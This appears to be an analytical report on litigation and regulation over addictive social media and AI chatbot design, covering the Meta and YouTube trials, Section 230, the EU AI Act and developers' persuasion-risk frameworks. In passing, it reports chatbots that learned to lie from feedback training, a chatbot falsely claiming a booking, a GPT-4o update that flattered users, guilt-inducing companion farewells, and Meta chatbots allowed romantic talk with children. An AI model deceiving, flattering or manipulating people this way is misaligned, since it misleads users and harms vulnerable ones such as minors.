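Kaley's lawyers relied heavily on Meta's own documents. One said that Meta had to attract children as "tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". Another said that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, though Instagram's minimum age is 13. Others showed that Meta allowed filters that "beautify" a user's face even though employees and 18 experts had warned that the filters could be harmful.

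The remark about tweens shows that Meta wanted young users, and the figure for 11-year-olds shows that it knew it had them. Only the warnings about filters show that people at Meta had heard about a specific harm and gone ahead. A filter is also a tool that somebody designed, rather than something a ranking model learned.

The executives disputed that their products were addictive. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that use could be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive". Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer, said his children used YouTube for hours a day and that it was good for them. Mark Zuckerberg also testified, but jurors did not find him credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

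Meta's main defence was that Kaley's turbulent home life had caused her problems, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. If an unhappy home and years of late-night scrolling both contributed to a girl's depression, a jury could think the home mattered more and still call the scrolling a substantial factor. The small average effects in the deactivation experiments don't contradict such a finding, because a court decides what harmed one person.

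YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. According to its records, Kaley watched Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos, for an average of one minute a day. Her lawyer replied that she often watched without logging in.

In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube followed on July 13.

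### Blaming the design and not the posts

Section 230, a provision in a 1996 law, has long made American platforms hard to sue by shielding them from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers got round it by treating the design of the apps as the companies' own conduct. They blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications, and the judge told jurors to ignore the content of anything she had seen.

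Kaley's complaint listed recommendation algorithms among the harmful features, but they fit this theory less well, because a decision about which post comes next is hard to separate from the post itself. Autoplay is much easier to show a jury, because engineers chose it and anyone can watch it work. American law is therefore easier to apply to features that people built by hand than to those that a system learned. This is one reason not to read the verdict as evidence that people, rather than machines, were the main source of the harm, and another is that nobody asked the jury to compare them.

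Companies also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. If it isn't, a feed that only predicts clicks might get less protection than one whose owner promotes opinions he agrees with.

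The two defences conflict, because a company claims free speech by saying the ranking is its own expression and claims immunity by saying the content belongs to somebody else. A federal appeals court relied on this conflict to rule against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died after the app recommended a dangerous challenge to her. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Courts outside its circuit don't have to follow the ruling, and many had previously treated recommendations as protected.

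### What New Mexico decided

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young people's mental health and the risk of sexual exploitation, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Unlike the Los Angeles jury, the Santa Fe jury was not deciding whether an app had injured a particular user. A company could break the consumer protection law by lying about its feed, even if the feed wasn't compulsive.

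The second half of the case dealt more directly with design. After a trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), he wrote that their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He compared Meta to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. The comparison fits unintended harm because a factory's owner can be responsible for pollution without wanting it.

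Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to limit teenagers' use to 90 hours a month, according to *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026). That limit is about three hours a day, so a fifteen-year-old could watch from nine until midnight every evening and roughly stay within it. Meta said it would appeal.

Biedscheid would not order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, and repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). He thought he had no power to remove features that a Los Angeles jury counted against Meta. The two decisions are compatible, because making a company pay for past harm is different from letting a court control how a platform presents speech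 in future. But if the appeal courts accept Biedscheid's reading of Section 230, the Los Angeles verdict will be harder to defend.

Meta lost another New Mexico case in the autumn, over deceiving users about the privacy of their data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). The case did not establish that Cambridge Analytica or Facebook could control anyone's vote.

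### A settlement that depends on rivals

The largest case over compulsive design ended without a verdict. In August, a group of states put Meta on trial in Oakland, California, for allegedly designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and hiding what the company knew. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that its internal studies found young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than it admitted publicly. The states also accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, even though few of them used it.

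Meta settled in the second week of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta makes about that much profit in a single quarter. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award to Texas, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

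The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also prompt them with clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed, according to Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta that requires design changes*. A settlement can include changes that a court might not be able to order, and this one covers features that the New Mexico judge had left alone three weeks earlier.

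Part of the agreement responds to competition. Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay a matching sum, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. If they do, Meta's own limit for teenagers also falls to one hour. Meta has publicly urged both companies to join.

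This looks like an attempt to escape the two-app trap, since Meta would pay extra for its rivals' restraint. But Meta may expect them to refuse, in which case the clause cuts its bill by 30%. Its earlier conduct also counts against the idea that it wants shared limits. In November 2025, Meta sued to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors on every large platform (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). A company that wanted equal restraint for everyone might have welcomed that law, though it could object to restrictions on speech and still want limits on time.

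No other injury case of this kind has reached a verdict since March. A Kentucky school district with 1,600 pupils sought more than $60 million to repair the damage it blamed on four platforms, but all four settled before the June trial (Thubron, *Meta settles a lawsuit that said it addicted students*). The next Los Angeles plaintiff settled with three companies and dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers settled with every defendant. Snap was the last to settle, on November 2, during jury selection or shortly after it (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

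Thousands of claims remain unresolved. Settlements bring money and sometimes new rules, but they don't establish what a company knew, and they keep executives and internal documents out of court. The public record of what companies knew may therefore grow more slowly than the number of resolved cases.

### Laws that don't ask about intent

Legislators can avoid the problem of proving what executives knew by writing laws that apply whatever they knew.

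| Law | What it requires | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | No, the effect can be enough |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks, including risks to wellbeing | No |
| California and New York laws on feeds | No personalised feed for a minor without a parent's consent | No, and nobody has to prove harm |
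| California law on companion chatbots | Disclosure that the companion is an AI, a plan for users at risk of suicide, and break reminders for minors | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI, as drafted | No design aimed at dependence, a reminder after two hours and an easy exit | Partly, since one rule concerns the aim of the design |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to covering harm that a machine originates. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities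 due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

Despite the word "purposefully", a system can fall under the ban even if its provider never meant it to manipulate anyone, according to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025). For instance, it may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human feedback. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to lie from training on feedback.

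The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban. A chatbot that falsely claims to have booked a ticket has deceived the customer, but a missed weekend in New York might not be significant harm. Encouraging someone to return to drugs probably would cause significant harm. One late night with a video app almost certainly wouldn't, though the Act's preamble counts harm that accumulates over time, at least when a system exploits a vulnerability such as age. The lawyer would also have to show that the feed impaired her decision, and autoplay arguably doesn't deceive anyone.

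The Digital Services Act fits compulsive feeds better because it does not require manipulation. In February 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. The Commission's case therefore covers how TikTok ranks content, an issue American courts have mostly avoided. The preliminary view is not a ruling, and TikTok can contest it.

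American state laws are blunter, restricting algorithmic feeds for minors whether or not a particular feed is harmful. *California attorney general seeks to help parents shield kids from social media* (He, 2024) describes the bill that became California's law, which would have required a parent's consent before a platform could show a minor an algorithmic feed and limited the hours for notifications. New York passed a similar law the same year. Under either law, a recommender that helped a girl find what she wanted and leave would face the same restriction as one that kept her up. This makes the laws easier to apply, but also easier to attack as restrictions on harmless speech. In 2025, a federal appeals court largely let California's law stand, but said that platforms had to challenge the rules on feeds individually because their algorithms differ, and Meta then sued.

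California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. If a user is known to be a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier version also targeted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. China's draft rules, published in December 2025, went further by forbidding companion chatbots to obstruct users who want to leave, which would cover the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. China's final rules took effect in July 2026.

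### When the product writes the words

Section 230 protects a platform from liability for information that others provide. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the company running it has a much weaker claim to that protection. The Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* notes that families have sued OpenAI, Character.AI and Google after relatives who used chatbots killed themselves.

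In one of the first such cases, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a companion character. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the character's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

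The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster dependence. OpenAI denied causing his death, and in its answer in court it listed his "misuse" of ChatGPT among the possible causes. It cited its terms of use, which forbid anyone under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent. OpenAI was referring to a user's conduct, whereas people who call persuasive media human misuse usually mean misuse by the company.

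The source of the harm is harder to identify in these lawsuits than in Kaley's. Everyone agreed that Meta had built Instagram's endless feed, but a chatbot's harmful sentence may come from its instructions, its training or the user's own requests. Company documents can sometimes settle the question. Reuters found company papers showing that Meta's chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to its article *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. If a written policy permits such conversations, the company can't easily blame an accident of training. Biedscheid, who had left the feed's algorithm alone, ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with children in New Mexico.

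### How developers classify persuasion

AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the company later rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list on April 15, 2025. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

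The revised framework tracks a risk only if it could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because its effects tend to build up slowly and many fade. Ten days after releasing the framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which it soon had to withdraw. The old persuasion category might not have caught the problem either, since it measured how well a model could change people's minds, not whether it would flatter them unasked.

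Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. DeepMind classes this as misuse by a person, so the threshold doesn't directly cover an AI companion that learns clingy behaviour because lonely users reward it.

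These companies now have a reason to test for manipulation beyond their voluntary frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess. OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI committed itself in Europe to assessing a risk that it had dropped from its own list.
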